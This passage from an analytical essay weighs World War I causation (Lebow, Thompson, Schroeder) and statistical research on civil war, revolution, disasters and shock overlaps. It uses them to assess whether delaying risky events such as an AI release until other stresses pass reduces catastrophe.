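|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 47 percent |
| 70 percent | 91 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

If diplomats could make the first year completely safe, the chance of war would fall from 19 percent to 10 in the top left cell, but only from 99.9 percent to 99.8 in the bottom right. Much of the dispute about 1914 is over which cell Europe was in.

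### Lebow's three chains

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow puts Europe in the top left. In his chapter in the Goertz and Levy volume, he traces the war to three chains of causes that met in 1914.

The first involved German war planning. Germany faced France on one side and Russia on the other, and its generals planned to defeat France before Russia could mobilise fully. This was the Schlieffen Plan, named after the officer who drew it up. But Russia was building railways and rearming, and the generals believed that by 1916 or 1917 the plan would no longer work.

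Leaders in Vienna worried about the Balkans. The wars of 1912–13 had doubled Serbia's territory and population, and Serbia was encouraging unrest among Austria-Hungary's Slavs. The third chain centred on St Petersburg. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1904–5, gone through a revolution, and been humiliated over Bosnia. Its leaders concluded that Russia could not back down again and remain a great power.

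Lebow thinks each chain ended in a "gestalt shift", an abrupt change in how leaders saw their position and what risks they would take. Russia's shift came in 1909, and Austria's and Germany's came in 1913–14. He estimates that if the Austrian and German shifts had been even two years apart, Austria would have been less intent on crushing Serbia, or Germany would have been less willing to encourage Austria.

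He also argues that few events could have served as the spark. The assassination had six effects, all of which were probably necessary:

- Austrian leaders believed they had to respond forcefully or invite further challenges.
- It outraged both Franz Josef and the German emperor, Wilhelm II, who had considered the archduke a friend.
- It removed the principal spokesman for peace in Vienna.
- It may have brought about the change of mind in the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg.
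- It let Bethmann-Hollweg win over the Social Democrats, without whose support he would not have risked war. They sympathised with Austria and detested the Russian regime.
- It allowed the emperor and the chancellor to approach war in small steps, telling themselves first that it was unlikely and then that Russia was to blame.

This rare event was also easy to avoid. The archduke had considered postponing his visit, and several people had warned him not to go. After one attacker threw a bomb at his car that morning, he could have left the city, but he went on. His driver then followed the cars ahead into the wrong street and stopped to back up in front of Princip.

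Without the murders, Lebow argues, the danger might have passed by about 1917. The German general staff would have had to give up the Schlieffen Plan, and its obvious replacement was a defensive strategy, which would have removed the reason to strike first. Russia might have had its revolution anyway and been too busy to support Serbia. Franz Josef died in 1916, and Franz Ferdinand, as his successor, would probably have tried to break the power of Hungary's ruling elite. The empire might then have faced a civil war instead of starting a foreign one.

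Some of the events that would have made Europe safer in this account are themselves severe stresses. Lebow expects that a revolution in Russia or a constitutional crisis in Austria-Hungary would have prevented a war because it would have used up that government's ability to act. In the load model, though, adding a stress makes breakdown more likely. The leaders of 1914 still had the capacity to respond to the assassination, and they responded forcefully because their fears had made them willing to take risks they had refused earlier. His account therefore supports the idea that a catastrophe may need several conditions at once, but gives much less support to the idea that those conditions do harm by exhausting capacity.

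Lebow's case for a short window also has a weak point, which Jack Levy, one of the editors, identifies. If German leaders could see their chance of winning slipping away, they had a reason to create another pretext before it was gone. A short window is therefore reassuring only if leaders don't notice it closing. Lebow's best reply is that Bethmann-Hollweg and the emperor found it very hard to decide on war even with the assassination as an excuse, and might not have done so without one.

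### Thompson and the next streetcar

In February 1965, after the Vietcong attacked an American barracks at Pleiku, President Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy urged him to start bombing North Vietnam. Bundy later acknowledged that he thought of Pleikus as streetcars, meaning that if one attack did not provide a pretext for bombing, another soon would. Lebow tells the story to argue that pretexts do not always come so reliably.

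The political scientist William Thompson, in the chapter that answers him, thinks suitable sparks are usually available. He compares underlying causes to dry firewood, which still needs a spark but catches fire more often than wet wood. If wars regularly follow a certain set of conditions, he argues, suitable sparks must be common enough under those conditions to take for granted. His example is the War of Jenkins' Ear, fought between Britain and Spain from 1739 and named after a severed ear that a Captain Jenkins brought to Parliament. The ear stirred up public anger, but some British politicians already wanted a larger share of the Caribbean, and Thompson finds it easy to imagine another incident setting off the war.

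He concedes that a spark can matter in its own right when it removes an obstacle to war, as Jenkins's ear did by weakening a reluctant government and the assassination did by killing a reluctant archduke.

Thompson is more interested in the three chains, and he thinks Lebow undercounts them. Adding Austria's annexation of Bosnia and Italy's seizure of Libya from the Ottomans in 1911 brings the number to at least five, and it keeps growing. He proposes that the chains all involve rivalries between pairs of states that have singled each other out as likely enemies. He lists 38 such rivalries worldwide for 1913, from Austria and Serbia to Bolivia and Paraguay. Fifteen of them come up in his retelling and extension of Lebow's account, all with at least one European member. He counts 21 rivalries of that kind in total, though his table lists 22.

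Rivalries vary in intensity, and Thompson thinks it is more than a coincidence that fifteen intense ones occurred so close together. He also thinks an unusually large number had become "ripe", meaning that war had become a conceivable way to pursue them. Arms races and alliances connected the rivalries, so a fight between one pair of rivals could draw in others. Goertz and Levy compare this to a "system accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that arises from unexpected interactions in a complex system. According to International Affairs Review's *Book Review* (2014), Thompson was still developing the argument nine years later with Karen Rasler, and treated the connections among rivalries as a key cause of the war.

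The number of ripe rivalries could matter more than any one spark. Suppose each ripe rivalry has a 5 percent chance per year of producing a fight, and any fight will spread into a general war. With three ripe rivalries, the yearly chance of a general war is 14 percent. With fifteen, it is 54 percent, and postponing one of them until the following year lowers that only to 51 percent.

The count of fifteen is weaker evidence than it looks, because Thompson took it from a narrative about how the war began, which would naturally mention the rivalries that led to it. To show that 1913 was unusual, he would need to count the hot rivalries in quieter years, such as 1895 or 1903, in the same way.

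### What had changed since 1912

Both men have to explain why the earlier crises passed without a general war. If Europe had been fully ripe since 1905 and every serious crisis had an even chance of starting such a war, the chance of all four passing without one would be about 6 percent. So either Europe became ripe late, as Thompson would say, or the earlier crises were the wrong kind of spark, as Lebow would say. The Balkan crises of 1912–13 are the most useful comparison because they involved the same region and many of the same people. The details here come mostly from Lebow.

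| | Balkan crises, 1912–13 | July 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Two hostile groups | The same |
| German generals | Pressing for war with Russia and France | The same |
| Russia | Resolved not to suffer another humiliation | The same, with a firmer cabinet |
| Provocation | Serbia's growth at Ottoman expense | The murder of the Austrian heir |
| German political leaders | Supported diplomatic settlements | Promised to back Austria |
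| Franz Ferdinand | Urged peace | Dead |
| Austria-Hungary | Considered war with Serbia three times and rejected it | Declared war |

The upper rows barely changed, so they explain little. German opinion clearly depended on the kind of provocation. In February 1913 Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, advised his Austrian counterpart, Conrad von Hötzendorf, not to attack Serbia. Moltke wanted a war, but he thought Germans would not support one that Austria had provoked against an apparently conciliatory neighbour. The assassination removed that difficulty.

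The assassination also changed who gave advice in Vienna. Franz Ferdinand was no pacifist, and he wanted more Austrian influence in the Balkans. But he was sure that attacking Serbia would bring in Russia, and he warned that such a war might overthrow the Russian dynasty, his own, or both. He doubted that the army was ready, and a war would have ruined his plans to reorganise the empire. As heir, with contacts throughout the armed forces and a personal friendship with Wilhelm II, he could oppose Conrad in a way few others could. Levy and Mulligan, who compared the Balkan crises with July 1914, also think his death removed the main advocate of peace.

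The historian Samuel Williamson isolates this effect by asking what would have happened if Princip had instead killed General Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, who was riding with the archduke. Vienna would still have had to respond to a terrorist attack, but it would have lost a supporter of war, and the archduke, its strongest opponent of war, would have survived. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, also opposed war in early July, and he and the archduke disliked each other so much that their agreement would have carried weight. Franz Josef would probably have sided with them. On this reading, the assassination provoked a crisis and immediately weakened the government's ability to handle it, so no timing rule could have separated the two.

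### How one crisis prepared the next

Lebow calls his three chains "largely independent". Thompson, quoting a version of this phrase, has "interdependent" instead, and that word fits the history better.

Austria's annexation of Bosnia in 1908 humiliated Russia and made its leaders determined not to give way again. It also led Serbs to form secret societies against Austrian rule, and men at the centre of these societies later supplied weapons to the archduke's killers. The German emperor and chancellor, however, expected Russia to back down in 1914 because it had done so in 1909. The 1909 settlement, which looked like a success for crisis management, left the two sides with incompatible expectations about the next crisis.

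Italy's attack on the Ottoman Empire in 1911 had similar effects. It gave the Balkan states an opportunity to attack too, and their victories enlarged Serbia, which alarmed Austria. Austria's apparent decline then alarmed Germany, which could not risk losing its main ally. Even precautions contributed to the war. France helped to pay for Russia's railways in the hope of restraining Germany, but German generals saw the railways as a reason to fight while they still could.

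The gaps between crises, which ranged from about three years to less than one, did not restore Europe's capacity to handle the next one. This problem is different from having too little time to recover. Armies could replenish their stores between crises, but a government that had backed down once was less able to back down again, and waiting did not repair its reputation.

The final step looks even less like chance. Lebow names the assassination as the catalyst for the near-simultaneous shifts in Vienna and Berlin. If he is right, the shifts had a common cause and would have come together in whatever year the assassination happened. He still finds their timing remarkable, because the two allies' problems had largely separate origins. His stronger argument for coincidence is that the underlying fears, of Russian railways in Berlin and of Serbia in Vienna, had matured at about the same time.

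Paul Schroeder, another contributor to the Goertz and Levy volume, prefers the image of a suspension bridge whose swaying feeds on itself until the bridge collapses. In such a system, the swaying produces crises like the one in 1914. He asks what could have kept the peace, rather than what caused the war, and concludes that leaders would have found it almost impossible to do everything necessary.

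### If leaders chose the war

All this assumes that governments went to war when they would have preferred to avoid it, which many historians dispute. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer published a book that placed the main responsibility on Germany, and his view dominated the debate for half a century. One version is the theory of preventive war. As International Affairs Review summarises it, Germany fought because its leaders believed the crisis of 1914 was their best opportunity to confront Russia before it became far stronger. Others put more weight on Vienna, where Conrad had long wanted to attack Serbia. Williamson is among those who challenge what he calls the "German paradigm".

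Levy and Vasquez ask why, if the preventive theory is right, Germany's leaders waited until 1914. The German army had been asking for such a war for years, and Germany would have had a better chance of winning an earlier one. Lebow answers that civilian leaders had not yet felt threatened enough to accept the risk. His explanation implies that the assassination mattered somewhat, even if the decision to go to war was deliberate.

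A government that wants a war can wait for a suitable crisis or invent one. The danger then comes from the government's intention, so a timing rule that keeps other stresses away from the crisis helps only if it makes an attack less attractive.

Preventive motives make delay even riskier. An actor that expects to grow weaker has limited time to attack, and may attack sooner if it learns that its opponent will soon be stronger. The same could happen with AI. If a government announced that its networks would be secure against a new class of attacks in eighteen months, it would give an adversary a reason to use those attacks before then. The government would do better to keep the date quiet or to secure the most valuable targets first.

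### What each reading would recommend

If Lebow is right, delay can prevent a catastrophe outright. Had the archduke postponed his trip, as he considered doing, the peace might have lasted until Germany changed its war plan. But the people who advised against the visit were worried about his safety. Nobody in June 1914 knew that Europe was inside a two-year window, and Lebow could identify it only in hindsight. A planner who uses this argument for AI should be able to name the condition that will improve during the delay and explain why they expect it to. In the earlier example of a release held back until a disputed election is settled, the reason would be the courts' timetable.

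If Thompson is right, delay helps little unless the underlying rivalries ease. A Europe that got through the summer of 1914 would have faced another crisis in 1915 with the same arms races and alliances. The extra year would have helped only if governments had used it to settle quarrels or loosen the commitments that let a local war spread. Delaying an AI release would likewise achieve little if it left hostile states just as suspicious of each other and banks' software just as full of flaws. In that case, the effort would be better spent reducing the suspicion and fixing the flaws.

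On balance, the evidence from Vienna supports Lebow's view that the assassination mattered a great deal, and the links between crises support Thompson's view that Europe kept producing dangerous occasions. The two views can both be right, because a different crisis in 1914 might well have passed without war, but each further crisis would have been another chance for the conditions for war to coincide.

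It is also unclear how much better a world without the war would have been. Lebow wrote a book on the question, and The Washington Times (2014) describes the two alternatives he imagined, one better than the real century and one worse. In the pessimistic version from his earlier chapter, Britain and America face a German-dominated continent in a long cold war, and both sides have nuclear weapons.

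One war cannot decide between theories as different as these. The historian Paul Kennedy, whom Levy and Vasquez quote, remarked that there is enough evidence from the war to support any hypothesis a strategist chooses. Levy and Vasquez add that many theories of conflict were developed from the 1914 case, so testing them on it proves little. The four earlier crises do not count as independent cases, because each altered the next. Lebow adds the Second World War and the end of the Cold War, which he also considers products of unlikely combinations, but he picked all three cases because they transformed the international system. His selection leaves out the occasions when the same conditions came together and little happened. Thompson proposes comparing many cases at once, including those in which no war followed.

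## Testing it against civil wars, revolutions and economic collapses

Economists and political scientists have studied civil wars, revolutions and economic collapses using the kind of comparison Thompson wanted, with data from thousands of country-years (one country in one year), most of them peaceful. Their work bears on whether a shock does much more harm in a country that already has some other weakness, which is a narrower question than what causes a world war.

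### Four cells

Researchers call this an *interaction effect*, and identifying it takes four numbers. Suppose the yearly chance of civil war is as follows (the figures are invented).

| | No shock that year | Shock that year |
|---|---|---|
| Strong institutions | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Weak institutions | 5 percent | 15 percent |

The shock adds 1 point where institutions are strong and 10 points where they are weak. The 9-point difference is the interaction. Someone who studied only the weak countries would conclude that shocks are dangerous, and someone who studied only the years with shocks would conclude that weak institutions are dangerous. Neither could tell whether the combination is worse than the sum of its parts, because that requires all four cells, including the one with strong institutions and no shock.

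The answer also depends on the scale. If the bottom right cell were 10 percent, the shock would double the risk in both rows. A researcher comparing ratios would report no interaction, while one comparing differences would report an interaction of 4 percentage points. Percentage points suit a timing rule better, because a planner wants to know how many catastrophes the rule would prevent. Studies of rare events often use logistic regression, which works with ratios of odds, so a finding of "no interaction" does not mean the combination is harmless.

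How long the weakness lasts matters just as much. In the earlier example, the agency that should coordinate software repairs has an acting head and a hiring freeze. Once the courts settle the election, the agency gets a director and can hire again, so a company that holds its model back until then moves the capability jump out of the bottom row. But if the agency has never employed engineers who could do the work, the same delay only moves the jump to another year in which the agency is weak.

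An interaction between two stresses is therefore a reason to change their timing only if both are temporary. If a shock interacts with a lasting weakness, that is a reason to repair the weakness. Both kinds of interaction appear in the data as bad outcomes when the two factors are present together, so it is easy to cite evidence of one as if it were evidence of the other.

### Growth collapses after 1975

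Many countries that had been growing well stopped doing so in the mid-1970s, when the world economy became much more turbulent. *Where Did All the Growth Go?* (Rodrik 1999) argues that the size of the external shocks cannot explain this by itself, because the shocks interacted with social conflict at home and the institutions that manage it. Growth fell most sharply in divided societies with weak institutions. Rodrik measured division by indicators such as inequality and ethnic fragmentation, and institutions by the quality of government, the rule of law, democratic rights and social safety nets.

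The mechanism, as he described it in a lecture on globalization, social conflict and economic growth, is that the turbulence set off disputes within each country. Governments that could manage the disputes were able to adopt the economic adjustments they needed, and the others went on to collapse. One can write the argument roughly as

damage = shock × division ÷ institutions.

A country with a shock of 2, division of 3 and institutions of 3 has damage of 2. A second country with the same shock and division but institutions of 1 has damage of 6. Doubling the shock would add 2 to the damage in the first country and 6 in the second.

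Inequality, ethnic fragmentation and the rule of law usually change over decades, so if the shocks of the 1970s had arrived five years later, they would have hit much the same societies. The disputes that followed were temporary, but the shocks started them, so nobody could have kept the two apart. The evidence also comes from one turning point that many countries shared, so it is closer to a single experiment in many places than to many separate experiments.

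### Disasters, aid and civil war

*The Logic of Political Violence* (Besley and Persson, 2010) begins with a model of two groups, one of which holds the government and its budget. Each group decides whether to spend resources on fighting, and institutions determine how much the winner has to share with the loser. If the winner must share equally, neither group gains by fighting, and there is peace whatever happens to the economy. If the winner can keep most of the money, lower wages or a larger budget make violence more attractive. As wages fall or the budget grows, the government first starts to repress its opponents, and beyond a higher threshold the opposition takes up arms too. The model predicts that shocks lead to violence only where institutions are weak.

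They tested this on 158 countries since 1950. They classified 26 countries as having strong institutions because these had some record of firm limits on the executive before 1950 and had kept such limits for more than 60 percent of the years since. They compared each country with itself over time, allowing for worldwide trends, to see whether civil war was more likely in a year with at least one flood, landslide, tidal wave or spell of extreme temperature.

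| | Share of years in civil war | Change in a year with a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Weak institutions | 15 percent | +4.3 points |
| Strong institutions | 2.8 percent | −3.6 points |

The effect of a disaster on civil war differs by 7.9 points between countries with weak and strong institutions. Disasters probably do not make the strong countries more peaceful, since those countries had few civil wars to analyse, and in a related test Besley and Persson could not distinguish the effect from zero. The finding holds when they also allow shocks to have a different effect in rich countries. It is weaker for a broader measure of violence that includes purges of political opponents. On that measure, a disaster adds 2.9 points under weak institutions, and the difference of 2.4 points between weak and strong institutions could easily be due to chance.

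Disasters seem to lead to war through foreign aid rather than lost income. They had no clear effect on income per head, but they raised aid by about a tenth, and Besley and Persson estimate that a tenth more aid goes with a chance of political violence about 2 percentage points higher. The pattern was similar for temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council. During the Cold War, holding a seat brought in aid from powers that wanted the country's vote, and it raised the chance of political violence by 9 percentage points compared with holding one after the Cold War.

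A seat on the Security Council uses up very little of a country's capacity to cope with trouble, and in the load model the aid that comes with it should even raise that capacity. If Besley and Persson are right, the extra money becomes a prize worth fighting for where institutions are weak, so the interaction they found is evidence that shocks and weaknesses combine, but poor evidence that they combine by overloading a country's capacity to cope.

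The study also doesn't show what happens when a normally strong government is weak for a few months, because Besley and Persson gave each country one rating for the whole period. They did so because they worried that violence might itself change institutions.

### Revolutions and the search for fragile states

Jack Goldstone's 1991 book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* is the best-known account of state breakdown as a joint failure. Goldstone argues that revolution becomes likely when the state's finances fail, the elite splits and ordinary people suffer enough to mobilise, all at the same time. He reasons that most states have people with grievances who might rebel, but a united and competent government has the military power to defeat them, so a rebellion succeeds when the people in charge are fighting each other.

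That risk requires the three failures to occur together, so it is closer to the idea behind a timing rule than anything in Rodrik. But Goldstone traced all three largely to population growth, which built up pressure over generations. A king who had postponed his budget crisis would have faced it later, with even more elites competing for positions.

Goldstone later worked on a statistical model for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the Central Intelligence Agency. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) examined 117 onsets of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, collapses of democracy and mass killings by governments. It matched each onset with three stable countries from the same region and year, and compared the countries as they were two years before the instability began.

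Four conditions were enough to classify just over 80 percent of both instability onsets and stable cases correctly, although the researchers had expected to need a complicated model with rates of change and interactions. The four were regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and severe state discrimination against a minority. The regimes most prone to instability were partial democracies with factions, where elections matter but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Their odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy. Adding economic growth, inflation or drought damage did not improve the model.

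Stresses can still do more harm together in this model, even though it has no interaction term, because the model is logistic and the scale problem applies. High infant mortality multiplies the odds of instability by 6.6. Suppose a full autocracy with low infant mortality has a 0.1 percent chance of instability. High infant mortality alone would raise that to 0.7 percent, and a factional regime alone would raise it to 3.6 percent. Together they would raise it to 20 percent, far more than the sum of their separate effects.

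The finding that growth and drought add nothing to the model is also less decisive than it seems. The main data come from two years before each onset, and Goldstone and colleagues got similar results with data from one year and four years before. All of these data could miss a recession that began a few months before a civil war. The model is good at identifying fragile countries but poorly suited to detecting what finally triggers a crisis in them.

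It does give some idea of how long a planner would have to wait. Almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had an onset within five years, and nearly 70 percent within ten. A six-month delay covers very little of that period. The figures may not hold today, because *The Future is a Moving Target*, a later reassessment, found that the model's predictive power varied a good deal over time and was highest in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and his co-authors had used to check it.

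### Counting coincidences against chance

Suppose a disaster preceded five of a country's eight outbreaks of conflict. That sounds like a pattern, but in a country with frequent disasters it could easily be luck. Event coincidence analysis is a way of telling the difference. Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

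1. List the dates of both kinds of event, here disasters and outbreaks of conflict, over a period of length T.
2. Choose a window, ΔT, within which two events count as coinciding. If the effect should take time to appear, add a lag, τ.
3. Count the outbreaks that had at least one disaster in the window before them, and divide by the number of outbreaks. This is the *precursor rate*. Then count the disasters that had at least one outbreak in the window after them, and divide by the number of disasters. This is the *trigger rate*.
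4. Calculate the precursor rate that chance alone would produce. A disaster that falls at random lands in a given window with probability ΔT/(T − τ). With N disasters, the chance that at least one lands there is 1 − (1 − ΔT/(T − τ))ᴺ.
5. Calculate how often chance would produce at least as many coincidences as the data contain.

Suppose the country with eight outbreaks had 20 disasters in 40 years. With a six-month window and no lag, ΔT/T is 0.0125, and the expected precursor rate is 22 percent, or about 1.8 of the eight outbreaks. The observed rate is five out of eight, or 63 percent. Chance would produce five or more coincidences less than 2 percent of the time, so the pattern is probably real. If each of the five outbreaks followed a different disaster, the trigger rate is 5 out of 20, or 25 percent. Both rates are accurate, but either could mislead if reported alone, because most outbreaks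 followed a disaster even though most disasters were not followed by an outbreak.

The formula works only if there are plenty of events, they occur independently and outbreaks are much further apart than the width of the window. Otherwise, the analyst has to simulate random dates. Clustering is a particular problem. If disasters and outbreaks both happen mostly in the dry season, they will coincide more often than the formula predicts, even if neither affects the other. Donges and colleagues suggest comparing the data with artificial series that keep the real pattern of gaps between events.

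The method also ignores the size of events, as is clear from *CoinCalc* (2016), which introduces software for it. A flood that kills ten people counts the same as one that kills ten thousand. If an analyst enters only the starting dates of stresses that last months or years, the method also ignores their duration, which is most of what a timing rule is meant to manage.

Schleussner, Donges and colleagues (2016), in *Armed-conflict risks enhanced by climate-related disasters in ethnically fractionalised countries*, applied the method to war. They counted a coincidence when a conflict broke out in the same month as a disaster, according to Carbon Brief's *climate related disasters raise conflict risk study says*. About 9 percent of armed conflicts over 30 years coincided with an extreme climatological event, such as a drought. When they pooled the three types of disaster they studied, they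 found a link only after accounting for ethnic division. In the 50 most ethnically divided countries, about 23 percent of conflicts began in the same month as a climate-related disaster.

Whether that rate is high depends on how often disasters happen. In a country with 60 disasters in 30 years, chance alone would put a disaster in the same month as 15 percent of outbreaks. A rate of 23 percent would be about one and a half times that, which is a real difference but far from showing that disasters start a quarter of all wars. The finding raises the estimated risk of conflict but does not establish that any particular disaster caused a war.

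Later work identified the weakness more precisely. PreventionWeb's *Climate disasters increase risks of armed conflicts* reports a study by Tobias Ide and colleagues in which disasters were linked to conflict only in countries that had large populations, were relatively poor and shut some ethnic groups out of power. A government can stop excluding ethnic groups, even though it can't do much about how many live in its territory. Ide therefore recommends making societies richer and more inclusive, which would repair the weakness. Without such changes, the same people would still be excluded when a later flood came.

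### Price shocks that started no wars

A country that depends on coffee or copper exports usually cannot control the world price, so swings in export prices are one of the cleaner tests of whether economic shocks cause conflict. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that price shocks had no effect on the start of new conflicts, "even large shocks in high-risk nations".

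The study covered 65 commodities from 1957 to 2007. For each country, Bazzi and Blattman built an index of export prices and scaled its changes by the importance of those exports to the economy. Bazzi's lecture slides, *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict* (2014), list the groups of high-risk countries they examined separately, including factional partial democracies, which the Task Force had found so dangerous, and countries that were poor, unequal or ethnically polarised. None of these groups responded systematically differently. In the four cells, the shock therefore added no detectable risk in either row.

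The result also contradicts Besley and Persson's explanation, because Bazzi and Blattman found little sign that a richer state tempts people to seize it. Bazzi himself gives several of the reasons to treat the result with caution. A higher commodity price can either reduce violence or increase it. In Colombia, violence fell in coffee-growing districts when the coffee price rose, since farm work paid better, but increased in oil districts when the oil price rose, since there was more to fight over. Such effects could cancel out in a national average. Studies that divide sub-Saharan Africa into small map squares have found that crop demand and mineral prices clearly affect local violence, while the effects of demand for crops and other exports were weaker for whole countries.

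Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, found a more basic problem using the same data. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each commodity in their price index by its share of exports a few years earlier. If unrest shuts down a cotton region two years before a civil war starts, cotton's weight falls and the index changes even if no world price has moved. The index therefore mixes price shocks with the effects of unrest that precedes war. Ciccone held the weights constant and found that, in 118 low- and middle-income countries, a typical large rise in agricultural prices (one standard deviation) cut the chance of a civil war starting by about 30 percent, for example from 2 percent a year to 1.4 percent.

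If Ciccone is right, economic shocks do affect the outbreak of war, but his headline figure is not evidence of the interaction because it is an average over all 118 countries. The effect was larger in sub-Saharan Africa, which is suggestive, but the region differs from the rest of the world in too many ways to identify which weakness is responsible.

These studies give moderate support to the claim that shocks do more harm where a lasting weakness exists. Rodrik, Besley and Persson, and the two disaster studies found this pattern using different outcomes and methods, but Bazzi and Blattman looked for it directly and did not find it.

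### What famous collapses leave out

Many people first learn about converging stresses from famous collapses, which are a biased sample. The Task Force's results can be used to estimate the size of that bias. Goldstone and his colleagues ranked countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using a model built only on earlier data, and then compared the rankings with what happened.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
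|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| All other country-years | 3 | 992 |

Instability began in 7 percent of country-years with the warning signs and 0.3 percent of those without them. The signs do matter, but 93 percent of country-years with them passed without an onset. A historian who studied only the 21 countries where instability began would find the signs in 86 percent of them and might reasonably think that such signs lead to disaster. Comparing the two rates also requires the country-years without an onset, which are in the right-hand column.

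Studies of collapse seldom record how often stresses overlapped in periods without a collapse. Writers choose the French Revolution or the fall of the Ming because the outcome was dramatic, then look for everything that was going wrong at the time, so the list of stresses grows as more historians study the case. Studying only collapses can't show how much more likely collapse is when stresses overlap, because that also depends on how common overlaps are in ordinary periods. Suppose nine out of ten famous collapses happened while several stresses overlapped. If such overlaps occurred in only 5 percent of ordinary periods, the odds of collapse would be about 170 times higher during an overlap. If they occurred in 80 percent, the odds would be only about twice as high.

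CrisisDB, a database of 168 historical societal crises, partly corrects this because it includes many episodes that are not famous. Some societies went through civil war or lost much of their population, while others came out with reforms and relatively little violence. This variety counts against the view that a serious crisis has one typical ending, and it fits the earlier observation that capacity can settle above its old level. But the database contains only crises, so it can help explain why some turned out worse than others, but it can't provide the periods in which stresses overlapped and no crisis followed.

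Academic publishing may select in a similar way, since a striking link between shocks and war is easier to publish than the absence of one. Bazzi and Blattman argued in an earlier version of their paper (2011) that errors and publication bias had probably distorted research on political instability.

### The thin evidence on temporary overlap

None of the studies above was designed to test what happens when two temporary stresses coincide. The closest evidence concerns shocks that arrive during a war. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a review, reports that fighting tends to die down for a while when a disaster harms the warring groups, but that rebels tend to fight harder when it weakens the state or helps them. So the overlap can be better or worse than the war alone, depending on whom the disaster hurts. If it would hurt the warring groups, keeping it from coinciding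 with the war would prolong the fighting.

Evidence on export prices points the other way. Bazzi and Blattman found weak evidence that wars were shorter and less deadly when export prices were rising. By the same reasoning, a fall in prices during a war would prolong it, as one would expect if two temporary stresses made each other worse. Bazzi calls the effect on how wars end moderate and its robustness unclear.

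The Task Force data are less useful here than they first appear. Half of the 141 episodes of instability were complex, meaning that they combined civil war, the fall of a regime or mass killing, either at once or in quick succession. But Goldstone and colleagues merged these events into single episodes because they regarded them as interdependent. When a civil war brings down a government, one crisis leads to the other, and the two would be hard to separate with a timing rule.

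Small numbers explain part of the shortage. The Task Force's 49 years of data contain about 7,500 country-years, and instability began in 1.9 percent of them. If recessions occupied a tenth of all years and disputed successions occupied a twentieth, independently of each other, they would overlap in about 38 country-years. At the ordinary rate, the expected number of onsets in those years would be less than one. If the overlap tripled the risk, it would be about two, too few for any statistical test to distinguish reliably from chance.

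Researchers could learn more from outcomes that are more common than state breakdown, such as lost output, deaths in a disaster or the months a legislature takes to pass a relief budget. They can already find overlapping stresses using counts of national shocks since 1970. They would have to compare these overlaps with each stress occurring alone in the same country, to avoid mistaking the effects of permanently weak institutions for the effects of stresses coinciding.

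## Calculating how often stresses overlap and what a timing rule saves

A timing rule can only prevent overlaps that would otherwise happen, so its value depends on how common they are. *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest recent count of national shocks. It combines six datasets on 175 countries from 1970 to 2019 and sorts the shocks into six categories: climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict. These include floods, currency crises, oil spills and terrorist attacks.

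### What a count of pairs can show

For each country and year, Delannoy and colleagues listed the types of shock that occurred and counted every pair. A country that had a flood, a currency crisis and a terrorist attack in 1991 contributes three pairs for that year. In general, n types make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from five types to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. The researchers then expressed the totals as a share of a theoretical maximum, in which every country suffers every type of shock every year.

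By this measure, shocks coincided more and more often from 1970 to about 2000. The rise was fastest in Asia, which came close to 1.75 percent of the maximum, while other regions peaked at between 0.5 and 1 percent. After 2000 the figure fell everywhere except in the Middle East and Africa, where it levelled off. The percentages are small partly because the maximum would require a meteorite impact and a radiation accident in every country every year. *The dynamics of polycrisis*, a summary from the lead author's institute, the Stockholm Resilience Centre, gives much higher figures, with up to 75 percent of shocks coinciding in Asia and 25 percent in the rich countries of the OECD, but these do not appear in the paper's text.

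More recorded shocks produce more overlaps by chance alone, so the rise to 2000 does not show that shocks became more closely connected. Suppose a database records floods in 20 of the 175 countries in a typical year and currency crises in 20, and the two are independent. The expected number of countries with both is 20 × 20 ÷ 175, or about 2.3. If better reporting doubles both counts to 40, the expected number quadruples to about 9.1, even though the shocks themselves have not changed.

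The recorded counts grew a great deal. Technological accidents went from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 300 in the early 2000s, then fell to about 200. Delannoy and colleagues suspect that more systematic reporting after 2000 explains the change in trend. The data on food production also stop in 2013, which removes some pairs from the last six years. The three most common pairs all include terrorist attacks, but chance alone would produce that pattern because terrorist attacks are by far the most frequently recorded type of shock.

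Unlike these counts, event coincidence analysis compares the overlap with what chance would produce. Donges and colleagues applied it to 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemics between 1950 and 2009, using simulated random dates as the baseline. About 20 percent of epidemics had a flood in the month before, clearly more than the random dates produced. More than half had a flood in the year before, but this is weaker evidence because a year is long enough to contain a flood by luck. For windows of between about three and nine months, they could not distinguish the real figures from chance. The link reappeared at 9 to 13 months, possibly because floods and epidemics both tend to come in the rainy season. Better reporting could also create a misleading link by concentrating recorded floods and epidemics in the later decades.

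Two other gaps in the shock counts matter for a timing rule. The counts leave out political crises and social unrest, so a disputed election would not appear in them. They also go by calendar year and ignore how long a shock lasts. A flood in January and a currency crisis in December of the same year count as coinciding, but a flood in December and a currency crisis the next month do not.

### The overlap formulas

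Structural engineers have a method that does use durations, because a roof that can bear a gale or a heavy snowfall may not bear both at once. Wen (1977), in *Statistical Combination of Extreme Loads*, treated the loads on a building as random events, each with its own rate, intensity and duration, and worked out how large the combined load was likely to get. Wen and Pearce (1981), in *Stochastic Models for Dependent Load Processes*, extended the method to loads that depend on one another.

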